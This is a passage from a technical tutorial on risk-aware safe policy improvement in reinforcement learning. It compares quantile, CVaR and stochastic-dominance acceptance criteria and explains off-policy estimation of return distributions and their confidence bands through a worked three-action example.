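- Both kinds of dominance require 0.1b ≤ 0.02, which gives the same limit. At b = 0.2 the candidate's F is 0.02, 0.34 and 0.66 at returns of 0, 40 and 60, compared with 0.02, 0.40 and 0.78 for the behaviour policy.

| Criterion | Best policy allowed | Mean return | Episodes that return 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | always B | 72 | 10% |
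| 50% CVaR | always B | 72 | 10% |
| 10% quantile | B almost always, C otherwise | just under 72 | just under 10% |
| 10% CVaR | B 20%, C 80% | 59.2 | 2% |
| Second-order dominance | B 20%, C 80% | 59.2 | 2% |
| First-order dominance | B 20%, C 80% | 59.2 | 2% |

The stricter criteria allow a gain of 3.6 points over the behaviour policy, compared with 16.4 under the mean criterion. All of the 3.6 comes from replacing A with C, and the share of B does not change.

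### Quantile or CVaR, and at which level

A quantile is easy to interpret. A hospital manager can understand a promise that nine episodes in ten will return at least 40, and can later check whether it held. A quantile also does not depend on the size of the very worst returns, which a log seldom contains.

The quantile rule does not depend on how bad the returns below the quantile are, which is also its main weakness. If B's bad outcome were −1,000 instead of 0, the 10% quantile rule would still accept a policy that picked B in 99% of episodes. The old policy's frequency of zeros hardly matters either, since a rule at the 5% level would let that frequency rise from 2% to just under 5%.

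A quantile rule can also reject a policy that every risk-averse person would prefer. *Efficient frontiers for portfolios under SSD and law-invariant risk measures* (2022) notes that value at risk respects first-order dominance but not second-order dominance, while CVaR respects both. Suppose the old policy returns 0 in 5% of episodes and 60 in the rest, and the candidate returns 58 every time. The candidate has a higher mean, 58 against 57, and no risk. A rule that compares 10% quantiles rejects it anyway, because its quantile is 58 and the old policy's is 60.

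CVaR counts how bad the worst outcomes are, and it would accept this candidate. Its difficulty is the choice of α. "Always B" has a higher CVaR than the behaviour policy at every level above 18%, the same CVaR at 18%, and a lower one at levels between 2% and 18%. At levels of 2% or less, both policies have a CVaR of 0 and the criterion rules out nothing. The highest mean that the criterion allows therefore jumps twice:

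| CVaR level α | Highest mean allowed |
|---|---|
| up to 2% | 72 |
| above 2% and below 18% | 59.2 |
| 18% and above | 72 |

A user who chose 20% as a round number would get "always B", because the average would include enough episodes in which B returned 80 to make up for the zeros. A user who chose 15% would get a policy that picks B in one episode out of five. It makes sense to estimate how often the bad outcome occurs under the old policy and how often a plausible candidate might produce it, and to set α near the second number rather than well above it. In the example, those frequencies are 2% and 10%.

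### The case for dominance and the case against it

The main argument for dominance is that nobody has to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Haskell and Jain make this point about a single utility function, which they consider hard to choose without a lot of information about the decision-maker. (They constrain the long-run distribution of single-step rewards rather than episode returns, but the argument carries over.)

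Suppose two doctors take returns of 40, 60 and 80 at face value but disagree about a return of 0, which one values at −50 and the other at −1,000. On the first doctor's scale, "always B" averages 67 and the old policy 54.6. On the second's, they average −28 and 35.6. The first doctor would therefore prefer "always B" and the second the old policy, and the two policies would tie if a return of 0 were valued at −205. Both doctors would prefer the policy that picks B 20% of the time and C otherwise to the old policy. It returns 0 exactly as often as the old policy, so its average is 3.6 points higher whatever value a return of 0 is given.

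The drawback of requiring this agreement is that the person with the most extreme view has a veto. Someone who valued a return of zero at minus one million would object if its probability rose from 2% to 2.01%, and that objection is enough for dominance to fail.

Extreme views cause the most trouble far out in the tails. Suppose the old policy's returns are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 9, and the candidate's with mean 60 and standard deviation 10. The candidate is more likely than the old policy to exceed any given return above −40. The two distribution functions cross at −40, ten standard deviations below both means, and each policy has a probability below one in 10²³ of returning less than that. The crossing still rules out first-order dominance, which between two normal distributions requires equal variances. Second-order dominance also fails because the candidate's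 variance is higher, and Guan and colleagues recall that it requires a mean that is no lower and a variance that is no higher.

Dominance is a partial order, and for many pairs of policies neither dominates the other. Cen and colleagues point out that this makes dominance awkward as a goal for learning, since there may be no policy that dominates all the others. This is less of a problem in safe policy improvement, where the reference is fixed. Dai and colleagues maximise the mean subject to the condition that the result dominates a reference, and their example is a portfolio that must dominate a market index. Even with a fixed reference, the condition rejects some improvements that most people would want, such as the normal candidate above.

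Cen and colleagues also object to the fixed reference. If two policies both dominate the reference and have the same mean, the method ranks them equally, even when one dominates the other. This can only happen with second-order dominance, because first-order dominance between two different distributions implies different means. A user can break the tie by choosing the policy with the higher CVaR.

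I expect most safety applications to need only second-order dominance. First-order dominance also protects people who would accept a worse average for a better chance of the top result. That is why, in the example, it rejects "always C" over two percentage points at the top of the scale, even though "always C" has a higher mean and no zeros. This protection makes sense when only outstanding results count, for example in a search for new materials where one success makes up for many failures.

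### Allowing a small violation

Strict dominance is also often impossible to prove from data. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024) explain in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* that, for a typical pair of distributions in which one dominates the other, there are pairs without dominance that are arbitrarily close to it, and no sample can distinguish them. For example, the best policies in the table above return 0 in exactly 2% of episodes, and a policy that did so in 2.0001% would break the rule. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that the inequality has to hold at all levels at once, which is hard to show with a finite sample. A tolerance makes the claim provable and limits the power of extreme views to veto a policy.

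The simplest tolerance is stated in points of return. With a tolerance of 2 points, the 10% CVaR may fall from 32 to 30, which lets the share of B rise to 25% and the best mean to 60. Each point of CVaR given up raises the best mean by 0.4 points, a trade-off that a user can judge.

For first-order dominance, the tolerance can be a probability. Cen and colleagues measure the largest gap between the two distribution functions over an interval. A user could require this gap to be at most 0.02, but that would still allow the share of zero returns to double from 2% to 4%, because a fixed margin on probabilities is loosest, in relative terms, for the rarest outcomes.

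Leshno and Levy proposed a third kind, almost stochastic dominance, in 2002. *Almost Dominance* (2023) states the first-order version, which requires the area between the two distribution functions where the candidate's is higher to be at most a fraction ε of the total area between them. For "always B", the candidate's function is higher by 0.08 between 0 and 40, an area of 3.2. The total area is 22.8, so the fraction is 0.14.

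The good area minus the bad area is the gain in the mean, so the condition is the same as

gain in mean ≥ (1 − 2ε) × total area.

At ε = 0 this is full dominance, and at ε = 0.5 it is the mean criterion. Baíllo and colleagues note that at 0.5 any two distributions can be ranked one way or the other. In between, the effect of ε on the example is uneven:

| Tolerance | Share of B | Mean return | Episodes that return 0 |
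|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59.2 | 2% |
| 10% CVaR may fall by 2 | 25% | 60.0 | 2.5% |
| F may be higher by 0.02 | 40% | 62.4 | 4% |
| Ratio ε = 0.05 | 26% | 60.2 | 2.6% |
| Ratio ε = 0.10 | 42.5% | 62.8 | 4.3% |
| Ratio ε = 0.14 | 99% | 71.8 | 9.9% |

The jump between 0.10 and 0.14 occurs because large gains among the good outcomes increase the total area, which allows more zeros. The ratio also ranks the policies in the wrong order for a cautious user. It is 0.33 for "always C", which never returns 0, and 0.14 for "always B". With ε = 0.2, the rule would accept B and reject C.

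Using the bad area without dividing avoids this. The area is 3.2 points for "always B" and 0.4 for "always C". Wu and colleagues use it, and so does *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which applies dominance to the harmfulness of language models. Both papers write the area in terms of quantiles, as the average over all levels of the amount by which one policy's quantile falls short of the other's. A limit on the area is easier to interpret than a limit on the ratio because the area is in points of return.

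### Dominance over part of the range

Another way to relax dominance is to require it only over a range of returns. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2006), which compares income distributions, shows that a test cannot establish dominance over the whole range when the distributions are continuous. If the candidate's sample is better throughout, the lowest observed return belongs to the old policy. At that return, the old policy's estimated F is 1/N, where N is its number of episodes, and the candidate's is 0. This difference rests on one episode, so its t-statistic is about 1 however large N is, while a test at the 5% level needs about 1.65. The calculation assumes separate samples from the two policies, and reweighting a log does not add information about the tail. The problem goes away when many episodes share the lowest return, as with the zeros in the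 example.

They test for dominance between a lower limit z₋ and an upper limit z₊, and propose reporting the smallest z₋ for which the test succeeds, much as one would report the end of a confidence interval. For an acceptance test, the user has to decide before seeing the data how low z₋ must be. Otherwise the procedure could always find some range in which the candidate looks better.

There is also an ethical argument for a lower limit. Davidson and Duclos quote Amartya Sen's view that escaping poverty means reaching an absolute standard, and others have argued that below some income a person cannot function normally in society. On this view, the number of people below the limit matters, but not their exact incomes. Restricted dominance fits this view because it does not allow the share of people at or below z₋ to rise, but does not constrain how far below they are.

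Restricted dominance can be unsafe because it does not distinguish between outcomes below the lower limit. If dropping a parcel and injuring a person both fall below it, a candidate policy may replace dropped parcels with injuries and still be accepted. The limit must therefore be below the worst outcome that the user wants to distinguish from the others. In the example, "always B" passes the test on a range from 40 to 80, since its F(40) is 0.10 compared with 0.40 for the old policy, but it fails on any range that starts below 40.

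The restriction can also apply to probability levels. *Subdifferentials of Convex Operators Valued in the Space of Integrable Functions* (2025) relaxes second-order dominance to an interval of levels, which amounts to requiring that CVaR be no worse for every α in, say, 5% to 100%. This suits users who have no natural return floor but do not expect to learn anything about events rarer than one in twenty. The 5% to 100% interval accepts the normal candidate above and rejects "always B". An interval starting at 18% or higher would accept both.

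Haskell and Jain note that if all the reference's returns lie between a and b, second-order dominance only needs to be checked at thresholds from a to b. They restrict the range because allowing every real number as a threshold causes major technical difficulties in the optimisation.

### When the mean is the right criterion

None of this is necessary when the returns of many episodes add up to one total and only the total matters, because good and bad episodes average out. Over 1,000 independent episodes, "always B" returns 72,000 on average with a standard deviation of about 760, and the old policy returns 55,600 with a standard deviation of about 540. The gap is more than 17 standard deviations of the difference, so "always B" will practically never produce the lower total. An online shop choosing advertisements is in this position, since a visitor who buys nothing costs it very little.

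*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows more generally that someone who respects first-order dominance and faces a large enough independent risk from elsewhere will choose between gambles as if only their means mattered. It builds on an older result about gambles that are small relative to a person's wealth, which people who maximise expected utility also judge almost entirely by the mean.

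Both arguments need the risks to be independent and to fall on the same party. A hospital that treats 1,000 patients can add up their returns, but a patient who gets a zero gains nothing from another patient's 80. The risks are not independent if one cause, such as a faulty sensor, produces many zeros on the same day.

The mean is also the right criterion when the reward already includes the user's attitude to risk. If zero correctly expresses how bad that outcome is, so that a 10% chance of it is worth accepting for a 90% chance of 80, then "always B" is the better policy and a tail criterion would wrongly reject it. The doctor who valued the zero at −1,000 could put that number in the reward and use an ordinary test of means. This works only if the number is right, which can't be checked from the log.

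## Estimating the new policy's return distribution from old data

Every criterion in the previous section compares the candidate's F with the behaviour policy's. The log gives the behaviour policy's F(x) directly, as the share of logged episodes that returned at most x. The candidate has no episodes of its own, so its F has to be estimated by reweighting the same log. Chandak and colleagues do this with a small change to the ordinary importance-weighted average.

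### Weighting a count instead of a return

Let 1{G ≤ x} be 1 for an episode that returns at most x and 0 for any other episode. F_π(x) is the average of this indicator under the candidate. With h standing for a complete episode and g(h) for its return, the derivation has three steps:

1. Add up the candidate's probabilities of all episodes that return at most x: F_π(x) = Σ Pr_π(h) 1{g(h) ≤ x}.
2. Multiply and divide each term by the episode's probability under the behaviour policy: F_π(x) = Σ Pr_β(h) × [Pr_π(h)/Pr_β(h)] × 1{g(h) ≤ x}.
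3. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w, so the sum is the average of w × 1{G ≤ x} over episodes that the behaviour policy produces.

The log is a sample of such episodes, which gives the estimator

F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ 1{Gᵢ ≤ x}.

The estimate F̂ is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs that could have arisen is exactly F_π(x) at every x. Chandak and colleagues also prove that the largest gap between F̂ and F_π over all x shrinks to zero as the log grows.

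The older method multiplies each return by its weight and averages w × G. The same three steps, with g(h) in place of the indicator, show that this gives the right mean. It gets the rest of the distribution wrong, because w × G is not a return that the candidate could produce. For "always C", the weighted return is 0 in the 80% of logged episodes that chose A or B, 200 in 8%, 300 in another 8% and 400 in the last 4%. These values average 56, which is C's true mean. But their 10% quantile is 0, which C never returns, and the nonzero values are all far above 80, the highest return possible. F̂ instead keeps a return of 40 at 40 and counts it as five episodes.

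### How far one episode moves the estimate

Suppose a log has 100 episodes, the old policy chose B in 20 of them, and 2 of those 20 returned 0. For "always B", each B episode has weight 5, so F̂(0) = 5 × 2/100 = 0.10, which is the true value. Logs seldom match the true frequencies exactly, and the table shows the estimate for other numbers of zeros among the 20.

| Zeros in the log | Chance of this many | Estimated chance of a zero | Estimated mean | Estimated 10% quantile | Estimated 10% CVaR |
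|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.05 | 76 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.10 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.15 | 68 | 0 | 0 |

One more or one fewer zero in the log changes the estimated probability by five percentage points. The behaviour policy's 10% CVaR is 32, so a user who only compared estimates would prefer "always B" whenever the log contained fewer than two zeros, which happens 40% of the time.

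The standard error of F̂(0) is 0.07 with 100 logged episodes and 0.007 with 10,000. Running "always B" for 100 episodes would give a standard error of 0.03, so measuring this tail to the same precision takes more than five times as many logged episodes as new ones.

### From F to the mean, the quantile and CVaR

The simplest way to get any other quantity is to treat F̂ as if it were the true F. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. Each logged episode carries a probability of wᵢ/n, and the three formulas are:

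- Mean: Σ (wᵢ/n) Gᵢ, which is the older weighted average again.
- Quantile: Q̂(α), the lowest logged return at which F̂ reaches α. In a small log F̂ may never reach α, and Chandak and colleagues then take the highest logged return.
- CVaR: Q̂(α) − (1/α) Σ (wᵢ/n) max(0, Q̂(α) − Gᵢ).

With one zero in the log, the CVaR formula gives 80 − (0.05 × 80)/0.1 = 40, as in the table.

The estimated mean is unbiased because it changes in proportion to F̂, so errors of +0.05 and −0.05 in F̂ cancel out. They don't cancel out in the quantile, which stays at 0 when F̂(0) rises from 0.10 to 0.15 but jumps to 80 when F̂(0) falls to 0.05. Over all possible logs of 100 episodes, F̂(0) averages 0.10, but the estimated quantile averages about 32 and the estimated CVaR about 21, although the true quantile and CVaR are both 0.

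For CVaR the bias is always upward, except in logs so small that F̂ never reaches α. CVaR is the maximum, over all thresholds x, of x − S(x)/α, where S(x) is the average shortfall below x. F̂ gives an unbiased estimate of S at each threshold, but the maximum tends to fall at thresholds where S is underestimated, and the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. On average, a plug-in estimate therefore makes a candidate look safer than it is. The bias shrinks as the log grows, but it is a good reason to base an acceptance test on a confidence band around F̂ rather than on the plug-in value.

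The same error in F̂ can affect some measures more than others. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) considers measures that have a constant L such that an error of at most ε in F, at every x, changes the measure by at most L × ε. For returns between 0 and D, the constant is D for the mean, D/α for CVaR and 3D² for the variance. The procedure estimates F once, bounds the largest error in that estimate, and multiplies the bound by each measure's constant. The error bounds for all the measures hold simultaneously, however many the user asks for, because they use the same estimate of F and the same bound on its error.

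In the example, the constants are 80 for the mean and 800 for the 10% CVaR. Going from two zeros to one changes F̂ by 0.05, so the mean can move by at most 4 points and the CVaR by at most 40. Both move by exactly these amounts. The quantile has no such constant. Raising F̂(0) from 0.0999 to 0.1 drops the 10% quantile from 80 to 0.

### When the estimate is not a proper distribution

F̂ can exceed 1. If 25 of the 100 episodes had chosen B, F̂(80) would be 1.25, and with 15 it would be 0.75. One remedy is to cap F̂ at 1. Another is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. For "always B", its estimate at 0 is the share of B episodes that returned 0, so 2 zeros among 25 B episodes give 0.08, compared with 0.10 for F̂.

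Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a bias. Chandak and colleagues show this with a log of a single episode, where the weight cancels out and the estimate is just the indicator. Its expected value is the behaviour policy's F rather than the candidate's. The bias shrinks toward zero as the log grows.

A third option comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*: weight the episodes that return more than x, and subtract the result from 1. Both routes are unbiased, but their errors differ a lot along the scale. These are the standard errors for "always B" with 100 episodes:

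| Return x | Estimating F directly | Estimating 1 − F and subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0 |

For a criterion about low returns, the direct estimate is clearly better. The 2022 paper recommends the opposite for risk-averse measures of reward, but its variance formula is consistent with the table. The advice fits costs, where the bad outcomes are the high values, and one of the paper's two test tasks measures costs. Huang and colleagues also combine the two estimates by using whichever has the lower sample variance at each x. In their experiments, the combination was never worse than either estimate alone.

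### What the estimator assumes

Like any importance-weighted estimate, F̂ requires recorded action probabilities and a behaviour policy that has some chance of taking any action the candidate might take (overlap). Episodes must also be independent, though each may come from a different behaviour policy. If only one of two clinics ever prescribes B, the other clinic's episodes violate the overlap condition for "always B". Chandak and colleagues note that the condition can then apply to the clinics jointly, provided the analyst knows both policies in full, not only the probabilities of the logged actions.

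The confidence band also requires known limits on the returns, though F̂ does not use them. Without a known lower limit, a rare and much worse return could be missing from the log, so no finite lower bound on CVaR is possible.

However, the estimator works even if the log doesn't record everything that matters about the situation. The candidate may even use different information from the behaviour policy. Chandak and colleagues give the example of an automated loan system whose old policy used race and gender, which a new policy may no longer use. The weights are still correct as long as the old system stored its action probabilities.

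### Adding a learned model

To evaluate "always B", importance weighting uses only the episodes in which the old policy chose B. A model can use more of the log. In a contextual bandit, the setting of the 2021 paper, each episode has one decision, and the decision-maker first sees a context c, such as a patient's test results. Let M(x; c, a) be a model's predicted probability that action a in context c returns at most x. The direct method estimates F by averaging the predictions for the candidate's actions over all the logged contexts. This estimate has low variance, but any error in the model carries over to it.

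The doubly robust estimator of Huang and colleagues starts from the model and uses the log to correct it:

F̂_DR(x) = (1/n) Σ [ M(x; cᵢ, π) + wᵢ (1{Gᵢ ≤ x} − M(x; cᵢ, aᵢ)) ],

where M(x; c, π) is the prediction averaged over the candidate's choice of action. The second part is the weighted average of the model's mistakes on logged episodes. Suppose the model predicts a 6% chance of a zero for B, and the log has 25 B episodes with 2 zeros. The model expects 1.5 zeros among 25, so the correction is 5 × (2 − 1.5)/100 = 0.025 and the estimate is 0.085. Plain weighting gives 0.10 only because the log happens to contain too many B episodes.

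When the action probabilities are known, the estimator is unbiased for any model fitted on separate data, however bad. A bad model costs variance. For "always B" at x = 0, the variance per episode is

0.45 + 4 (m − 0.10)²,

where m is the predicted chance of a zero. Plain weighting is the case m = 0, with a variance of 0.49. A perfect model reduces it to 0.45, and a model that predicts more than 20% does worse than no model at all. The remaining 0.45 is the randomness in B's own returns, which a model cannot remove. At x = 80 a perfect model reduces the variance from 4 to 0. The gain is therefore greatest where F is close to 1, and in the lower tail, which matters most to the stricter criteria, it is only 8%.

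The name "doubly robust" refers to what happens when the analyst has to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities. The bias at x is then the average, under the candidate, of

(1 − β/β̂) × (M − true probability),

where β̂ is the estimated action probability. It vanishes if either the probabilities or the model is right. If the analyst puts B's probability at 0.25 instead of 0.2, plain weighting estimates the chance of a zero at 0.08 on average. Adding the 6% model raises that to 0.092, closer to the true 0.10 even though both ingredients are wrong.

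The subtraction can make F̂_DR negative or make it fall as x rises, which no distribution function does. Huang and colleagues replace its value at each x with its highest value up to that x, then limit the result to the range from 0 to 1.

One test of the estimators used classification datasets turned into logs. An item's features are the context, the possible labels are the actions, and the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy followed the candidate 10% of the time and otherwise chose uniformly at random. Over 500 runs on PageBlocks, where the doubly robust estimator's model fitted well, that estimator needed about a tenth of the data that the weighted estimators needed for the same error. On OptDigits, the model fitted poorly in small samples, and the doubly robust estimator was worse than plain weighting until the log passed about 1,000 episodes.

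These experiments provide little evidence about tails. The rewards are only 0 or 1, so the error rate determines the whole return distribution, and estimating F is hardly different from estimating the mean.

### Why long episodes are hard

The weight of an episode is a product with one factor per decision, so the average squared weight, E[w²], grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Huang and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that the largest error of the capped F̂ falls in proportion to √(E[w²]/n) in large logs, and that in the worst case no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The table shows E[w²] when the three-action decision repeats several times in one episode.

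| Candidate | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 5 | 3,125 | 9.8 million | 9 × 10³⁴ |
| B 20%, C 80% | 3.4 | 454 | 206,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| A 50%, B 25%, C 25% | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.7 |

An E[w²] of 454 means that the log must contain roughly 454 times as many episodes as it would if the candidate and the behaviour policy were the same. Even the candidate in the last row, which moves only ten percentage points of probability away from A, has an E[w²] of about 3,500 at 200 decisions. For long episodes, plain weighting works only for candidates that stay very close to the behaviour policy.

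A model avoids the product of weights by learning from individual decisions. In 100 episodes of ten decisions, the log has about 200 choices of B, about 20 of which gave zero. The estimated chance of a zero from B is therefore 0.10, with a standard error of 0.02. The estimated chance of at least one zero in ten decisions under "always B" is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Importance weighting needs episodes in which the old policy chose B ten times in a row, and most logs have none.

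The model's estimate depends on an assumption about how the decisions are related. Suppose that one patient in ten always returns 0 on B and the other nine never do. The log shows the same 10% rate, so the model still estimates the chance that a patient has at least one zero as 0.65, but the true chance is 0.10. If the model's state doesn't include whatever distinguishes these patients, more data will not correct the error.

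### A doubly robust estimator for sequences

In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, so F has a recursive form. The return from now on is at most x exactly when the return from the next step on is at most (x − r)/γ, where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. For example, if x = 60, r = 20 and γ = 0.9, the return from the next step on must be at most 44.4.

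Huang and colleagues build a model by counting transitions and rewards in the log, and then compute a predicted F for every state and action by working back from the last step. Their doubly robust estimator repeats the bandit correction at every step:

F̂_s(x) = M_s(x) + w × ( F̂_s′((x − r)/γ) − M_s,a(x) ).

M_s is the model's prediction at the current state, M_s,a is its prediction once the action is known, s′ is the next state, and w is the weight of this one action. The correction removes much of the variance from the behaviour policy's choice of actions, but not the variance from random rewards and transitions.

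How much variance must remain is the subject of their Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. Let P_h be the candidate's chance of finishing with a return of at most x, as seen from the state reached at step h. The bound is

(1/n) Σ E_β[ (weight of the actions before step h)² × variance of P_h given the episode so far ].

The last term of the sum covers the final outcome, when P_h is 1 or 0. For a single decision on "always B" at x = 0, the formula gives 0.45/n, the same as the doubly robust estimator's variance with a perfect model. Huang and colleagues prove that the two variances are also equal for longer episodes in environments where each state can occur at only one step. The formula still contains the squared weights, so a perfect model does not generally remove the exponential growth. It does if transitions and rewards are deterministic, because every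 variance in the sum is then zero.

The ten-decision calculation above is more precise than this bound allows because it assumes that B behaves the same way at every step. The bound covers environments where each step has its own unknown probabilities, so the first nine decisions provide no information about the tenth.

### Experiments with 200 steps

Huang and colleagues compared the estimators on two simulated tasks with episodes of up to 200 steps. In Cliffwalk, a 4 × 12 grid, the reward is −1 for each move and −100 for stepping off a cliff. They added a 5% chance of slipping towards the cliff. The other task was the diabetes simulator, with six possible insulin doses. The reward at each step was +1 if blood glucose was in the healthy range, −1 if it was too high and −2 if it was too low. They ran Cliffwalk 1,000 times and the diabetes task 100 times, and measured the errors in F, the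 mean and the CVaR at the 25% level.

The doubly robust estimators had lower error than the weighted ones in both tasks and on every measure, though with very small logs the model alone could have even lower error. In Cliffwalk, the model alone estimated the good tail of the return distribution well and the bad tail badly, while the doubly robust estimators did well on both tails. Estimating F first and computing the mean from it added little error compared with estimating the mean directly. Only the weighted estimator was less accurate this way with small logs, and the difference disappeared as the logs grew.

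All of these tests, like those of Chandak and colleagues, used behaviour policies that mix the candidate with random choices. This guarantees overlap and limits the weight of each action. If the behaviour policy follows the candidate half the time, for example, no weight can exceed 2. A real candidate comes from a learning algorithm, and the old policy's designers did not have it in mind, so neither overlap nor small weights are guaranteed.

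Even with this advantage, whole-episode weighting breaks down at 200 steps. Suppose the candidate policy always gives the same dose in a given situation, and the behaviour policy follows it 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the six doses at random. The two policies then match at any one step with probability 0.917, and at all 200 steps in about one episode in 36 million. In every other episode the weight is zero from the first mismatch on, and the doubly robust estimator relies on the model for the remaining steps. Its good results at this length therefore depend heavily on the model's quality.

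### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

*A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) extends these methods to episodes that never end, where a whole-episode weight does not exist. It estimates a return distribution for every state and action, whereas a Q-function gives only the mean. Methods of this type start from a guess, replace it with the distribution of "reward plus γ times the guess at the next state", fit the result to logged steps, and repeat. They use single steps, so they need no product of weights, but the state must contain everything that affects the future. The problem of the hidden group of patients also applies here.

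*Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings* (2025) considers single decisions and represents the outcome distribution by a kernel mean embedding, which is the average of a similarity function centred on each outcome. The embedding suits comparisons between whole distributions, but a quantile or CVaR criterion would also require recovering F from it.

*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) estimates quantiles directly. It trains a neural network to output the entire quantile function, whereas earlier methods estimated quantiles at a fixed set of levels. The paper claims that estimating the full distribution takes the same sample size as conventional methods need for the mean alone. That is plausible for the distribution as a whole, but it cannot hold for every rare event. Small logs from the three-action example often contain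 no zeros, and no method can learn how often an outcome occurs from a log that doesn't contain it, unless the analyst supplies other information.

Marginalised importance sampling also avoids the product of weights. It weights each logged step by how much more often the candidate visits that state than the behaviour policy does, instead of by the whole history of actions. This is enough to estimate the mean return, which is the sum of the average rewards at each step. It is not enough for F, because whether the return is at most x depends on all the rewards together. Adding the reward so far to the state solves this in principle, because two histories that reach the same state with the same running total then count as one. But this also multiplies the number of states, and each needs enough data. Huang and colleagues listed the extension to F as future work in 2022.

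## Testing the candidate and deciding whether to accept it

An estimate of the candidate's return distribution can be far from the truth, as the example with zero, one or two zeros in the log showed. An acceptance test therefore needs a confidence band, which is a lower and an upper curve that contain the whole true F between them with probability at least 1 − δ. For the candidate, the upper curve matters most because it shows how bad its returns could be, given the data.

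### The band for the old policy

The log comes from the behaviour policy, so a standard result gives the band for F_β. Let F̂ be the share of n logged episodes that returned at most x. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, says that the largest gap between F̂ and F over all x exceeds

Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

with probability at most δ. With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, Δ is 0.043, so an observed F̂(40) of 0.40 puts the true value between 0.357 and 0.443. A test that needs only one of the two curves can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which lowers the margin to 0.039.

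*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) applies DKW to computer models that are too large to analyse exactly, so the analyst simulates them many times instead. One band bounds the mean, the quantiles and CVaR at the same time, so δ does not have to be divided among them. On a coupon-collecting model, going from 100 to 1,000 simulations narrowed the interval for the 30% CVaR from 4.56–10.14 to 7.28–9.21.

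Quantile bounds don't always tighten like this. Budde and colleagues describe a variable that equals 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its median is 1, but a valid upper bound on the median stays at 2 however large the sample, because the lower curve at 1 is always slightly below 0.5. The behaviour policy's 40% quantile has the same problem, since F_β(40) is exactly 0.40. Its 10% quantile does not, because F_β jumps from 0.02 to 0.40 without taking any value near 0.10.

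### Why the same band fails after reweighting

DKW assumes that every episode raises F̂ by the same step, 1/n. Chandak and colleagues list three ways a reweighted log breaks this assumption: the steps have different heights, they don't add up to 1, and the episodes may come from several behaviour policies.

The error is large even in a small example. For "always C", F(60) is 0.80, and each logged C episode moves the estimate by 5/n instead of 1/n. With 100 episodes the DKW margin is 0.136, but F̂(60) differs from 0.80 by more than that in about half of all logs, while the band should fail in at most 5%.

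One fix is to widen the margin. Huang and colleagues prove a DKW-style inequality for the reweighted F̂ (capped at 1), with a margin that depends on the largest weight or on the average squared weight. The ordinary inequality is a special case. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) does not require the weights to have a maximum, but it covers only episodes with a single decision.

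### Confidence intervals at key points

Chandak and colleagues build the band from ordinary confidence intervals:

1. Choose K returns κ₁, …, κ_K, called key points.
2. At each key point, compute X = w × 1{G ≤ κ} for every test episode. The average of X under the behaviour policy is F_π(κ), so any confidence interval for a mean gives an interval for F_π(κ). Allow each interval a failure probability δᵢ, with the δᵢ adding up to at most δ.
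3. Join the intervals. F never falls as x rises, so an upper limit at κ also holds at every lower return, and a lower limit at κ also holds at every higher return.

The probability that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the δᵢ. If none fails, the true F is inside the band everywhere.

The placement of the key points affects how tight the band is. An upper limit on F(0) does not bound F(1), so a return of 1 takes its limit from the next key point up. If that point is 40, the upper curve jumps to the limit for F(40) immediately after 0. In the three-action example, key points just below 40, 60 and 80 avoid this jump. Chandak and colleagues choose the points by cross-validation to minimize the area inside the band.

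High Confidence Policy Improvement caps large contributions, which is safe for a lower bound but not for an upper limit on F, because the cap would make F look smaller and the candidate safer. The analyst can use the largest possible weight in place of the cap. When that weight is very large, the analyst can instead compute a capped lower bound on the weighted share of episodes that return more than x, and subtract it from 1.

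### One curve gives every lower bound

Let U be the upper curve, and suppose returns lie between known limits G_min and G_max. The worst distribution the band allows is the one whose distribution function is U itself, so the lower bounds are simply U's own mean, quantile and CVaR:

- Mean: G_max − ∫ U(x) dx.
- Quantile: the smallest x with U(x) ≥ α.
- CVaR: G_min + (1/α) ∫ max(0, α − U(x)) dx.

Suppose the candidate that picks B 20% of the time and C 80% is tested on 1,000 episodes whose frequencies match the true probabilities exactly. With δ = 0.05 split equally among the three key points, normal-approximation intervals give U = 0.029 below a return of 40, 0.413 from 40 to 60, and 0.759 from 60 to 80. The concentration inequality described earlier, with c set to 4 (the largest weight) and its margins added instead of subtracted, gives 0.078, 0.491 and 0.848 for the same ranges.

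| | True value | Lower bound, normal approximation | Lower bound, concentration inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59.2 | 55.4 | 50.1 |
| 10% quantile | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10% CVaR | 32 | 28.2 | 8.6 |

The CVaR bound worsens most because it depends on a probability of 2%, where the concentration inequality's margin is almost 6 percentage points. The quantile bound doesn't change because U stays below 10% until the return reaches 40.

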